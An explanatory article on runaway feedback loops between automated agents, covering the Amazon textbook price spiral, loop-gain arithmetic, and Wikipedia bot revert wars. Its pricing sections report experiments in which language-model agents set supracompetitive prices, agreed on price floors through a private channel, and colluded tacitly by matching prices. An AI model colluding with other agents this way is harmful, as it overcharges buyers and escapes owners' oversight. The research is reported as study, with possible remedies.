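# Runaway feedback loops between automated agents: how interacting programs escalate without anyone intending it

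## What a runaway loop between automated agents is

In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon climbed to $23,698,655.93 because two booksellers' pricing programs each kept resetting their own price to a multiple of the other's. Neither seller had chosen that figure. Both prices dropped below $150 soon after the peak, when "somebody ultimately noticed" (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

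A runaway feedback loop between automated agents occurs when programs that respond to one another push some quantity well past what their owners wanted and continue until something stops them. The quantity may be a price, a volume of trades or a number of hostile acts. Recorded cases come from bookselling, stock markets, shared web pages and, in 2026, an experiment with coding agents.

### Agents, loops and escalation

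An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each act. A bookseller's script that checks a rival's price every night and lists at two per cent less is an automated agent, but a far more sophisticated program that drafts trades and waits for a broker to press a button is not. A goal-directed agent is an automated agent that chooses among many possible actions to reach an objective, rather than applying one fixed rule. The bookseller would have a goal-directed agent if the script were replaced with a program whose objective was to earn as much as possible from the stock, and which could change prices, withdraw a listing or buy the rival's copy.

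In a language-model agent, a large language model plans the steps towards the objective and uses software tools to carry them out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes a cycle in which the model plans, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, the outcome comes back to the model as new input, and the model plans again. In the framework, "plans" means that the agent produces output people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, and implies nothing about understanding or intent. A runaway loop does not require any program to have intentions, so words like "retaliate" do not imply intent either.

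The relevant difference between the two kinds of agent is predictability. Anyone who knows a fixed rule can work out its response to any input in advance. A goal-directed agent may respond differently to the same act on different days, because its response depends on what it has observed since and what options it has.

In a feedback loop, an agent's action prompts responses from other agents, and those responses become new input to the first agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that such a loop can dampen a system's behaviour as well as amplify it. Amplifying loops existed before computers. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give the example of the peacock's tail, which evolved through females' choice of mates over many generations. They also mention "thrashing", in which processes competing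 for a computer's memory swap it so often that the swapping slows the work that would have ended the competition. They think some runaway processes could be good, such as discoveries that make further discoveries easier.

Escalation is a feedback loop in which each agent responds to the other's last action with a stronger one. Two programs that spend years undoing each other's edits, always with the same single edit, are in a feedback loop but are not escalating. Accidental conflict is interaction that harms the agents on both sides, or third parties, and that none of the people behind the agents chose.

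### What "accidental" can mean

People call an outcome accidental when no one foresaw it, when no one wanted it, or when no one built the agents to compete. A case can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

After watching the Amazon listing for some days, Eisen could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit. The sellers had not foreseen the spiral, but anyone who knew both pricing rules could have. Larger systems are harder to predict because, as Gabriel and colleagues note, the conditions under which an amplifying loop forms may not be obvious. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) uses the term "accidental steering" for cases where several agents together alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. He traces such failures to agents' models of one another, which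 are always approximate, and many of which treat the other agents' behaviour as noise.

People can foresee an outcome that none of them wants and still bring it about. Two governments in an arms race, for example, may both foresee the result and keep buying weapons, each because the other does.

The definition of accidental conflict depends only on what the people behind the agents chose, so it can cover programs built to compete, and even dangers the owners had been warned about. Manheim stresses that failures between agents can occur even when no designer intended to build conflicting systems. Two bots that undo each other's edits, for example, may both exist to improve the page. By contrast, the trading programs active in the Flash Crash, the sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on 6 May 2010, were designed to compete for profit, and the researchers in the 2026 experiment deliberately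 gave the coding agents incompatible goals.

### Loop gain

Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. Call the gain g and the initial disturbance x(0). After one round the disturbance is g · x(0). The second round multiplies that result by g again, giving g² · x(0), and so on, so that after n rounds

x(n) = g^n · x(0)

With a starting disturbance of 100, three values of g give very different histories:

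| Rounds | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 100 | 259 |
| 25 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,083 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 11,739 |

If the gain, g, is below one, the disturbance dies out. At one it persists, and above one it grows, doubling about every seven rounds when g is 1.1. After one round, the first and last columns differ by 20. After fifty rounds, the larger is more than 20,000 times the smaller. A runaway loop is a feedback loop whose gain stays above one until something outside the agents' rules, or a limit built into them, stops it.

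A gain g below one does not guarantee safety if the disturbance recurs. If something adds a fixed amount c in every round, the quantity settles at c/(1 − g), which is ten times c when g = 0.9.

Two rules that are harmless separately can be harmful together, because the gain depends on the whole loop. Suppose two neighbouring shops each have a program that sets the power of their loudspeakers according to the music it picks up from next door, ignoring walls and distance. The first program plays at 0.95 times the neighbour's power, and the second at 1.2 times. Next to a steady source of 10 watts, the first would settle at 9.5 watts and the second at 12. But if the programs respond to each other and the second shop starts at 10 watts, the first plays at 9.5, the second rises to 11.4, the first to 10.8, and the second to 13. Each trip round the loop multiplies the power by 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14,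 so after ten rounds the second shop is playing at 37 watts.

Testing either program on its own would not have revealed a fault. The louder program is harmless when paired with one that plays at 0.8 times the volume it detects, because the combined gain is 0.96 and the noise fades. An owner who knows only one program's rule cannot tell whether the noise will grow or fade. Eisen identified the same condition for escalation in the Amazon case, where two sellers' adjustment factors multiplied to more than one. He expected that more than two sellers would produce stranger patterns that were harder to untangle.

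The gain of a real loop also varies with circumstances. In a market, it depends largely on liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell in quantity without moving the price. When liquidity is lower, a given sale pushes the price down further and triggers a stronger response from any program that sells on falling prices. A loop's gain can therefore stay below one for years, then rise above one in a single afternoon when liquidity falls.

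### Limits and delays

Growth of 14 per cent a round cannot continue for ever. Suppose the second shop's amplifier cannot exceed 100 watts. It reaches that ceiling in round 18, the first shop settles at 95, and the growth ends. Both shops stay at almost ten times the level they started from, because the ceiling stops the growth without reversing it.

A circuit breaker goes further by halting an automated process when a set limit is passed, so that people or slower processes can respond. Gabriel and colleagues want such mechanisms built into systems of interacting AI assistants, partly because some changes are harder to reverse than to make. They cite research on the evolution of human cooperation in which a small shift in conditions can end cooperation in a population, and only a larger shift in the opposite direction restores it. On that view, it matters a good deal how early the breaker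 trips.

The formula for gain counts rounds rather than hours, so a slower loop gives people more time to step in. Fifty rounds take seven weeks when agents respond once a day, roughly the pace of the Amazon pair, and less than a minute when they respond once a second. Hammond and colleagues regard speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes. Competition favours trading programs that act much faster than their human overseers, who then have little time to react when a loop starts.

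A delay between observing and acting can also make a correcting rule unstable. For example, a program might subtract 1.1 times whatever error it measures, a slight overcorrection. With fresh readings, an error of 10 becomes −1, then 0.1, and is soon negligible. If each reading is one round old, the program keeps correcting an error that has already changed, and the sequence runs 10, 10, −1, −12, −10.9, 2.3, 14.3, with each swing wider than the last. So slowing a loop down helps only if the agents do not act on stale information in the meantime.

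### Telling a loop between agents from other failures

Many automated disasters involve no loop between agents. In August 2012, an automated order router at the US brokerage Knight Capital had 212 customer orders to fill. It produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes this to defective old code on one server, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The router could keep sending orders without a response from any other program.

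We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether the trouble would still grow if every other agent's behaviour stayed fixed. In that case, Knight's router would still have kept sending orders, but the loudspeakers would have settled after one adjustment.

The same check rules out some failures that involve several agents. Manheim offers a toy model in which each agent i can push a shared quantity by an amount α_i. Pushing helps the agents' goals up to a threshold a and does harm beyond it. Every α_i is smaller than a, but their sum is larger. Three irrigation programs that each draw 4 units from a well able to supply 10 would fit this model. Each is safe alone, but together they overdraw the well, and this can happen without any of them responding to the others. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues observe that trading agents with similar strategies may all sell at once because they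 rely on the same signal. A news report would be a common cause of their sales without creating a loop, whereas the price would be a common cause and also create a loop, because their own sales push it down.

These distinctions affect the remedy. Better testing of its own software could have saved Knight, but testing a program in isolation cannot reveal feedback gain that arises only when it interacts with another firm's program.

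### Why price spirals serve as models of conflict

Researchers who worry about fighting between machines often begin with booksellers and stock exchanges, because price spirals and arms races have a similar structure. In both, each side's move is the input to the other side's next move. Hammond and colleagues list both financial crashes and military conflicts as possible products of feedback loops, citing Lewis Fry Richardson's 1960 work for the military case. Markets are also easier to study than wars, which are rarer and leave far less complete records. Market records show in numerical detail who did what and when, and researchers can sometimes use them to recover the exact rules behind a price.

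The similarity of structure has to be tested in each case. Part of the difficulty is the word "conflict", which Hammond and colleagues define very broadly as any outcome between parties with partly different interests in which at least one could have done better without another doing worse. They acknowledge that the word usually means something narrower. Under their definition, a fishery that AI agents empty is a conflict, and so, plausibly, is a book priced at $23 million that no one will buy. But calling a price spiral a conflict in this sense provides no evidence about violence.

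The agents differ too. A pricing script applies its multiplier whatever the consequences, and the resulting price may hurt no one. A goal-directed agent in a fight can hold back, negotiate, or attack in a way that no single gain figure describes. Hammond and colleagues treat the strategies of adaptive agents as variables in a dynamical system, so the response to a given act changes as the agents learn. That could either worsen escalation or damp it. Hammond and colleagues also allow that robust AI systems might avoid some of the errors of judgement that lead people to escalate.

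Applying a conclusion about markets to a battlefield therefore requires evidence that the agents there respond to one another without a person in between, that they tend to answer an act with a stronger one, and that nothing stops them before they do damage. The Amazon listing met all three conditions, though on a small scale and in bookselling.

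## The Amazon pricing bots and the $23.7 million textbook

In early April 2011, a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Eisen's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon for another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new ones. A seller called profnath wanted $1,730,045.91 for one new copy, plus $3.99 shipping. Another seller, bordeebook, wanted $2,198,177.95 for the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

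Eisen first thought the prices were a graduate student's joke, but both sellers looked genuine. One had more than 8,000 customer ratings from the previous year and the other had more than 125,000. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day.

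Eisen kept watching and worked out both sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. The two prices stayed close for several hours, until bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Adam Goucher, replying to a copy of Eisen's post on a mathematics mailing list, found that the ratios varied by only about one part in a million.

Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 106.23 × 1.270589. Judging from the prices, bordeebook's program was evidently still running with its rule unchanged, and whoever stepped in did so at profnath's end. Neither seller explained what had happened, and neither they nor Amazon answered questions for CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011).

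The prices soon rose again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and two days later CNN found a new copy at $976.98. Eisen thought the escalation had resumed, but at one round a day from $134.97, the old pair of rules would have raised bordeebook's price to only about $562 by 25 April. When The Register published *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out, and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

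### The arithmetic of the spiral

Write a for profnath's multiplier and b for bordeebook's. The loop gain is their product:

ab = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

At one round a day, bordeebook's price rose by 26.8 per cent a day and doubled about every 2.9 days (ln 2 / ln 1.2684).

This rate closely matches the record. Applying it for ten rounds to $2,198,177.95, the price at the first sighting, gives a figure within $50 of the actual peak. CNN says Eisen began watching on 8 April, ten days before the peak on 18 April.

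No one recorded where the spiral began, but it plausibly started from prices like those after the reset, when profnath charged an ordinary price and bordeebook's rule produced a price of $134.97.

| Rounds from $134.97 | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.82 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |
| 51 | $24.9 million |

The price peaked at about 51 rounds, between the last two rows of the table. If the spiral began near $135 and ran at one round a day, it started in late February, about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's lab saw it. For the first eight days, bordeebook's price would have been under $1,000, which is high for a textbook but not absurd.

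Profnath's rule did almost nothing to slow the climb. A seller whose rival multiplies by 1.270589 has to charge less than 1/1.270589, or 78.7 per cent, of the rival's price to bring the gain below one. Profnath undercut by only 0.17 per cent, when it would have needed to undercut by more than 21 per cent.

### Price wars in the other direction

When two sellers each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's, the loop gain is ab, the product of the two multiples. If the gain is below one, the result is a price war in which both prices fall until they hit a floor. If each seller undercuts the other by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, which halves the price about every 17 rounds.

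Many sellers undercut by a fixed sum instead. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers could use outside software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. If two such programs compete, the price falls by $2 every round, so a $50 book reaches zero in 25 rounds unless one of them has a minimum price.

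When one seller subtracts a fixed amount and the other multiplies, the starting price can determine whether prices rise or fall. Suppose a seller always charges $1 less than bordeebook, and bordeebook still multiplies that seller's price by 1.270589. After one round, bordeebook's price P becomes 1.270589 × (P − 1), which equals P when P is about $4.70. Prices rise if they start above that point and fall if they start below it, so the same two programs would raise the price of a $10 paperback and lower the price of a $4 one.

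Downward spirals seem to be much more common than upward ones. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, Gregory (2011), a rare-book dealer whose firm prices by hand, describes most used-book prices as racing to the bottom. Many end at one penny, and the seller makes money from the difference between what the buyer pays for shipping and what the postal service charges. He adds that the pricing programs cannot take edition or condition into account. Dice's *Big Data Tools Could Crash Amazon Pricing* (2012) warns that sellers who keep readjusting to one another may drive a price almost to zero or up to an absurd level.

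A falling price cannot go below zero, and long before that it attracts buyers, so the seller has orders to fill at a loss and a reason to check the listing. A rising price has no natural limit and produces no orders to alert the seller, who may have thousands of titles and see nothing unusual in one rare book that hasn't sold for six weeks.

The Amazon pair also changed prices slowly. Researchers at Northeastern University tracked more than 16,000 items on Amazon for a 2016 study and found sellers' programs changing prices tens or even hundreds of times a day, according to The Markup, a technology news site. These sellers were competing for the "Buy Box", the default offer a customer gets by clicking "Add to Cart". At a hundred rounds a day, the 51 rounds from $134.97 to the peak would take about twelve hours.

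### What one price cap would have done

Suppose profnath had told its program never to charge more than $200. Starting again from $134.97, bordeebook's price rises to $171.20 after one round and $217.15 after two. Profnath's program would then charge $216.78, but the cap limits it to $200. Bordeebook's program multiplies that by 1.270589 to get $254.12. Its price stays there because it depends only on profnath's price, which no longer changes.

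A single cap is thus enough to protect both sellers, even if neither knows the other's rule, and it does not matter much which of them sets it. If bordeebook had set the $200 limit, it would have stopped at $200 and profnath at $199.66.

Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold repricing software, told CNN that sellers could easily avoid such prices by setting ceilings and floors. He compared the episode to a car with an accelerator and no handbrake and called it "a very basic mistake". Eisen similarly said that the programs had no built-in sanity check. Price limits were already familiar in 2011, but at least one of the two sellers had to set them to prevent the escalation.

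A check against the rest of the market would also have worked. Used copies were listed on the same page at $35.54 throughout, but the two programs evidently compared only the new copies. A rule that stopped repricing once a new copy cost, say, twenty times the cheapest used one would have ended the escalation at about $711.

### Why the sellers may have chosen these rules

Eisen was guessing when he explained the two multipliers. He supposed that profnath had a new copy in stock and wanted to undercut other sellers by as little as possible. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since a seller who always charges 27 per cent more than a visible rival should expect few sales.

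He considered that bordeebook might be relying on some buyers to pay a little extra for a seller with many more good ratings. But he preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not have the book. In that case, it had copied someone else's listing and would buy that copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a profit. One of Anderson's readers remarked that this was not new, because bookshops had long used catalogues to sell titles they did not stock.

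Gregory describes a different reason to overprice. A seller who knows nothing about a book can ask slightly more than everyone else, hoping buyers will think the copy is special. He says some sellers use both strategies, usually underpricing but occasionally overpricing, perhaps under another name. Either motive would fit a multiplier above one.

If Eisen was right about bordeebook, each rule was reasonable as long as the other seller set its price independently. Profnath treated bordeebook's price as a sign of what buyers would pay, and bordeebook treated profnath's price as the cost of obtaining the book. Once each price was based only on the other, neither reflected what buyers would pay or what the book cost to obtain.

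### How much harm the spiral did

The conflict was accidental and its stakes were very small. Nobody reported a sale at any of the inflated prices, and a buyer who just wanted to read the book could get a used copy for the price of a restaurant meal. The clearest losers were the sellers, who for some weeks had no realistic chance of selling a new copy, and anyone who specifically wanted one.

The case is mainly useful as evidence of how such a loop works. The record includes both pricing rules to several digits, the dates, the peak price and the reset. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only example. But the case is little guide to how often these loops cause damage, because the absurd price protected buyers. A loop that stopped at twice the normal price could do more harm, since some people would pay it.

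### Pricing agents that learn from their profits

The booksellers' programs did not respond to whether anyone bought the book. A program that adjusts its prices according to profit gets that feedback, because a price no one will pay earns nothing. Economists have studied, mostly in simulated markets, whether competition between such programs leads to low prices or high ones.

The usual simulation is called Bertrand competition. In each period every seller sets a price, buyers respond, and the sellers learn their profits before the next period. Economists compare the outcome with two benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

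*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, traces the subject to research on pricing bots from 1999, before the textbook case. That research already described feedback loops in which bots watched a rival and retaliated. The best-known result comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much profit each price tends to bring. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the higher level, which made undercutting unprofitable.

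Q-learning programs often need long training before they reach such prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues tested whether large language models, which need no training for a particular market, would do the same. Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model and describes the original design in detail in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). In the original experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each received the prices and its own results for the last 100 periods, along with its own notes from the previous period. The agents had no other means of communication, and their instructions did not mention colluding or retaliating.

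Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In one, they also warned it against undermining profitability. In the other, they mentioned exploring aggressive prices and noted that a lower price can sell more. Prices ended above the competitive level in both conditions, but they were much higher with the profitability warning, sometimes even above the monopoly price.

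To find out why, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed worry about a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices than it had in the original run. They also fitted an equation in which agent i's price depends on its own last price and on that of its rival j:

p_i(t) = α + γ · p_i(t − 1) + δ · p_j(t − 1) + error

Both γ and δ were positive, which is consistent with a pattern of reward and punishment but doesn't establish one, because profnath's fixed rule would also produce a positive δ. The rewound runs are better evidence because the researchers changed the agents' notes directly in those runs.

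The equation's coefficients also determine whether prices settle or spiral upward. If two agents share the same coefficients, each round multiplies their average price by a gain of γ + δ and then adds α. If the gain is below one, the average settles at α/(1 − γ − δ), which may be high but is finite. The booksellers' rules had a gain above one and no constant term, so their prices had no level at which to settle.

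Garra's replication with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 found a weaker effect. The competitive price in this market was 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925. With the wording that favoured high prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the wording that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive price. So some models tend to set high prices under some instructions.

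### When language-model agents price high

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues set up a market where high prices should be much harder to sustain. All sellers offer identical goods, and whoever charges least in a period gets all 1,000 units of demand, with ties split equally. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Most programs in the study chose from 21 prices between those limits, spaced 0.013 apart.

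Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other here. If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 0.26 × 500 = 130 in that period. If one drops its price one step to 0.347, it takes the whole market and earns 247. Undercutting remains profitable until both prices are two steps above cost, where each seller earns 13 and would still earn 13 after another cut. The competitive range for two sellers is therefore the three lowest prices, from 0.10 to 0.126.

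Bichler and colleagues paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, for ten million periods. Of the 28 pairings, 25 finished in the competitive range. The main exception was UCB, a method that favours options it has tried too seldom to judge. Prices stayed close to the ceiling when two copies of UCB were paired, so a program can end up with high prices without reasoning in words.

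The researchers then gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash two kinds of job. In one, modelled on the design of Fish and colleagues, it set a price every period after seeing the full list of recent prices, including its rival's. In the other, it saw only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 periods it gave each price a probability, and the software drew prices using those probabilities. Buyers kept 15 per cent of the surplus the market could produce when both sellers had the full list, and 95 per cent when both had only summaries. The 15 per cent figure corresponds to an average selling price of about 0.32.

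Further runs, in a market with differing products, separated the effects of these choices. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, and doing both lowered it further. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the direction of these effects is better supported than their size.

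Bichler and colleagues observed a spiral close to the Amazon one when they paired a language-model agent with a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a period without one. From the third period, the agent charged exactly what the rule charged. Because their prices were equal, both made sales, so the rule raised its price a step and the agent followed. They reached the ceiling of 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there. Their prices climbed by a fixed step rather than the fixed percentage seen on Amazon, and this was a single run.

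The price ceiling in that market is the most that buyers will pay. If the pair had priced above it, both would have lost all their sales, and the rule would have lowered their prices again. The two booksellers' programs did not adjust their prices in response to sales.

Results were less regular when the agents differed. In one run, an agent with the full price list held its price at 0.36 for the last 100 periods. Its rival, which saw the same prices in summarised form, matched the 0.36 two-thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time. The rival took 66 per cent of the profit, and together the two earned 98 per cent of what a monopolist would. Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. A run with three full-list agents swung repeatedly between low and high prices, while one with four settled at the ceiling. Each of these markets ran only once, so the results show what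 can happen but not how often.

The same model sometimes cut prices to earn more profit. Against four conventional learners, the agents that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that had not yet learned to charge less. Buyers in those markets kept 72 to 84 per cent of the surplus.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Unlike Bichler and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic let its agents communicate in a pricing game. It described the game in its August 2026 post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which also describes its coding-agent experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at identical wholesale prices, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

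When the agents had a private channel, one wrote to the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by reading a public board of listings and matching one another's prices to the penny.

Rosenman recommended that booksellers set a price floor, among other safeguards, to prevent a race to the bottom. But rivals can still charge less than a floor that one seller sets for itself. An agreement among all the sellers on a floor would remove the competition, and between human sellers it would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing.

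Anthropic links the result to a lack of variety. Agents built on the same model and placed in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so none of them departs from the arrangement. Markets with agents from several companies might behave differently. The post is good evidence that agents can find such an arrangement quickly, but it does not give the number of games played or how far prices rose above cost, so it is poor evidence of how much buyers would lose.

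### Whether the pursuit of profit prevents the spiral

The experiments suggest that agents pursuing profit would avoid a $23 million textbook but might still charge buyers too much. The first half has a simple basis in the demand formula that Fish and colleagues, Garra, and Bichler and colleagues all used for differing products. With two sellers who both charge p, each one's share of the demand is

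q = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (2 · e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1)

and each one's profit is (p − 1) · q, since a unit costs 1. At the monopoly price of 1.925 each earns about 0.34 a period. At a price of 3 each would earn about 0.035, a tenth as much, and at 10 practically nothing. An agent that keeps raising its price soon has a strong reason to stop.

However, the experiments do not fully test this. In the market with identical goods, no one buys above a certain price, and Fish and colleagues gave their agents a price ceiling in the instructions. Some of the GPT-4 runs still went above the monopoly price, so the profit signal does not guarantee that agents stop at the most profitable point. The signal also depends on frequent sales. For an out-of-print book that sells twice a year, a learning program would get little more feedback than profnath's did.

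The evidence for the second half is stronger, but it depends on the setup. Researchers have now found prices above the competitive level with several models and in more than one kind of market, but changing the wording or what the agents see can remove most of the effect. Real markets also involve stock levels, customers who search, and sellers that update at different times, which Bichler and colleagues list as missing from their simulations.

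Such coordination, where it occurs, would harm buyers more than the textbook spiral did and would be harder to notice. The monopoly price in the market with differing products is 31 per cent above the competitive one. If a book should cost $100, a shopper would probably not find $131 absurd, and many would pay it. A cap set at several times the usual price would have stopped profnath and bordeebook, but it would never block a 31 per cent increase.

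Other remedies have had some success in simulation. In Garra's tests, a warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that acted at random had the largest effect. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could show pricing agents delayed or summarised market data instead of rivals' exact prices, but they warn that this would not guarantee competition. In one of their mixed markets, hiding the rival's price from one agent lowered the average selling price from 0.36 to 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range.

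## Bots that undo or answer each other without end

The two booksellers' prices climbed because every round multiplied them by more than one. When two programs instead keep undoing each other's changes, each round leaves things as they were, so the loop has a gain of one. Such a loop can run for years before anyone notices.

The best-studied cases come from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots to repair links, check spelling and remove vandalism. These bots are automated agents with their own user accounts, and in 2014 they made about 15 per cent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions.

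### Counting reverts on Wikipedia

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, analysed edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years, from 2001 to 2010. They looked for reverts, in which an editor undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. They found these by computing a hash of the article's full text after every edit. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the text does, so two matching hashes mean that the article has returned to an earlier state. The method works in any language and doesn't require knowing what an edit was about.

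They identified 1,549 bots and compared reverts between bots with reverts between people. The figures for English Wikipedia were:

| | Between bots | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per editor over the decade | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which at least one revert was returned | 46% | 9% |

The averages varied by language, from 24 reverts per bot on German Wikipedia to 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Bots revert one another often mainly because they make so many edits. Per edit, people on English Wikipedia reverted each other about 40 times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore warn against reading the first row as proof that bots conflict more than people do.

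Bots differed from people more clearly in how the exchanges went. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of reverts in each direction between two editors, the study defines two measures:

imbalance = |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

reciprocity = (number of changes of direction) / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

Two bots that take strict turns for 40 reverts have an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 1. If one person reverts another 40 times and is never reverted in return, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0. Bot pairs tended to take turns, while reverts between people tended to go one way. Bots were also slower, typically waiting about a month between reverts, whereas the gaps between people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year.

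Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate may end up in "continuous disagreement", which wastes resources and can block progress on an article. They suggested that the cause was a lack of formal coordination between bot owners. They found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions.

### An update that looks like a fight

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and then examined what the edits did. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. That gave them the background to interpret the edits, but also some stake in the site's reputation.

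One of their examples concerns the Wikipedia article on relations between Japan and the United States. When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that forwards readers to the new title. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in this article's title with a longer dash, so the hyphenated page became a redirect. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash. The hyphenated page now forwarded readers to a page that forwarded them again, which Wikipedians call a double redirect. Within five hours Xqbot, a bot that repairs double redirects, had changed the hyphenated page to redirect straight to the spaced title.

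Seven months later a third editor removed the spaces from the title. DarknessBot, running the same code as Xqbot, then pointed the hyphenated page back at the unspaced title. This restored the exact text from before Xqbot's edit, so the hashes match and the method counts it as one bot reverting another. But each bot was responding to a person who had renamed the article, not to the other bot, so there was no feedback loop between them. If people had then left the title alone, neither bot would have edited the page again.

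### A real dispute between two rules

Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice, once as the destination and once as the text to display. FrescoBot, which tidied links, shortened any link in which the two names were identical, without changing what readers saw.

FrescoBot shortened Mathbot's links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 back-and-forth reverts. If that total counts both bots' edits, a full round took about six weeks, which matches FrescoBot's schedule, so the slower bot determined how often the loop repeated. The two developers did not disagree about how the lists should look, and a developer ended the loop once someone raised it on a discussion page.

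A similar loop ran much faster in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The pair made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 pages. When several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

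Both loops were accidental conflicts, since the bots' work went to waste and nobody had chosen that, but neither escalated.

### How common the real disputes were

Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. In 93.9 per cent of them, the reverted bot never responded on that article. Only 1.5 per cent were part of exchanges in which the same two bots made more than two reverts on one article. The median delay before a revert was 62 days.

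This result differs from the earlier one, that 46 per cent of bot pairs on English Wikipedia returned a revert, because the two studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined everything that two bots did to each other across the whole encyclopedia, so two link-repairing bots that tidied up after each other on different articles would look as if they were fighting. Geiger and Halfaker counted article by article, which comes closer to what most people would call a fight.

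Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by type, applying more than 60 search patterns to the short summaries that bots attach to their edits. They also checked random samples of the actual changes. Repairs to double redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the total. At most 4 per cent could be conflicts, and their best estimate was about 0.5 per cent. That estimate covers reverts that were made within 180 days, belonged to repeated exchanges on one page, and either were known fights, mentioned reverting or fitted no routine category.

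The method can miss faults because a summary describes what the owner meant the bot to do, even when the bot does something else. While CyberBot II was damaging references, its summaries still described the edits as rescues. The random samples reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

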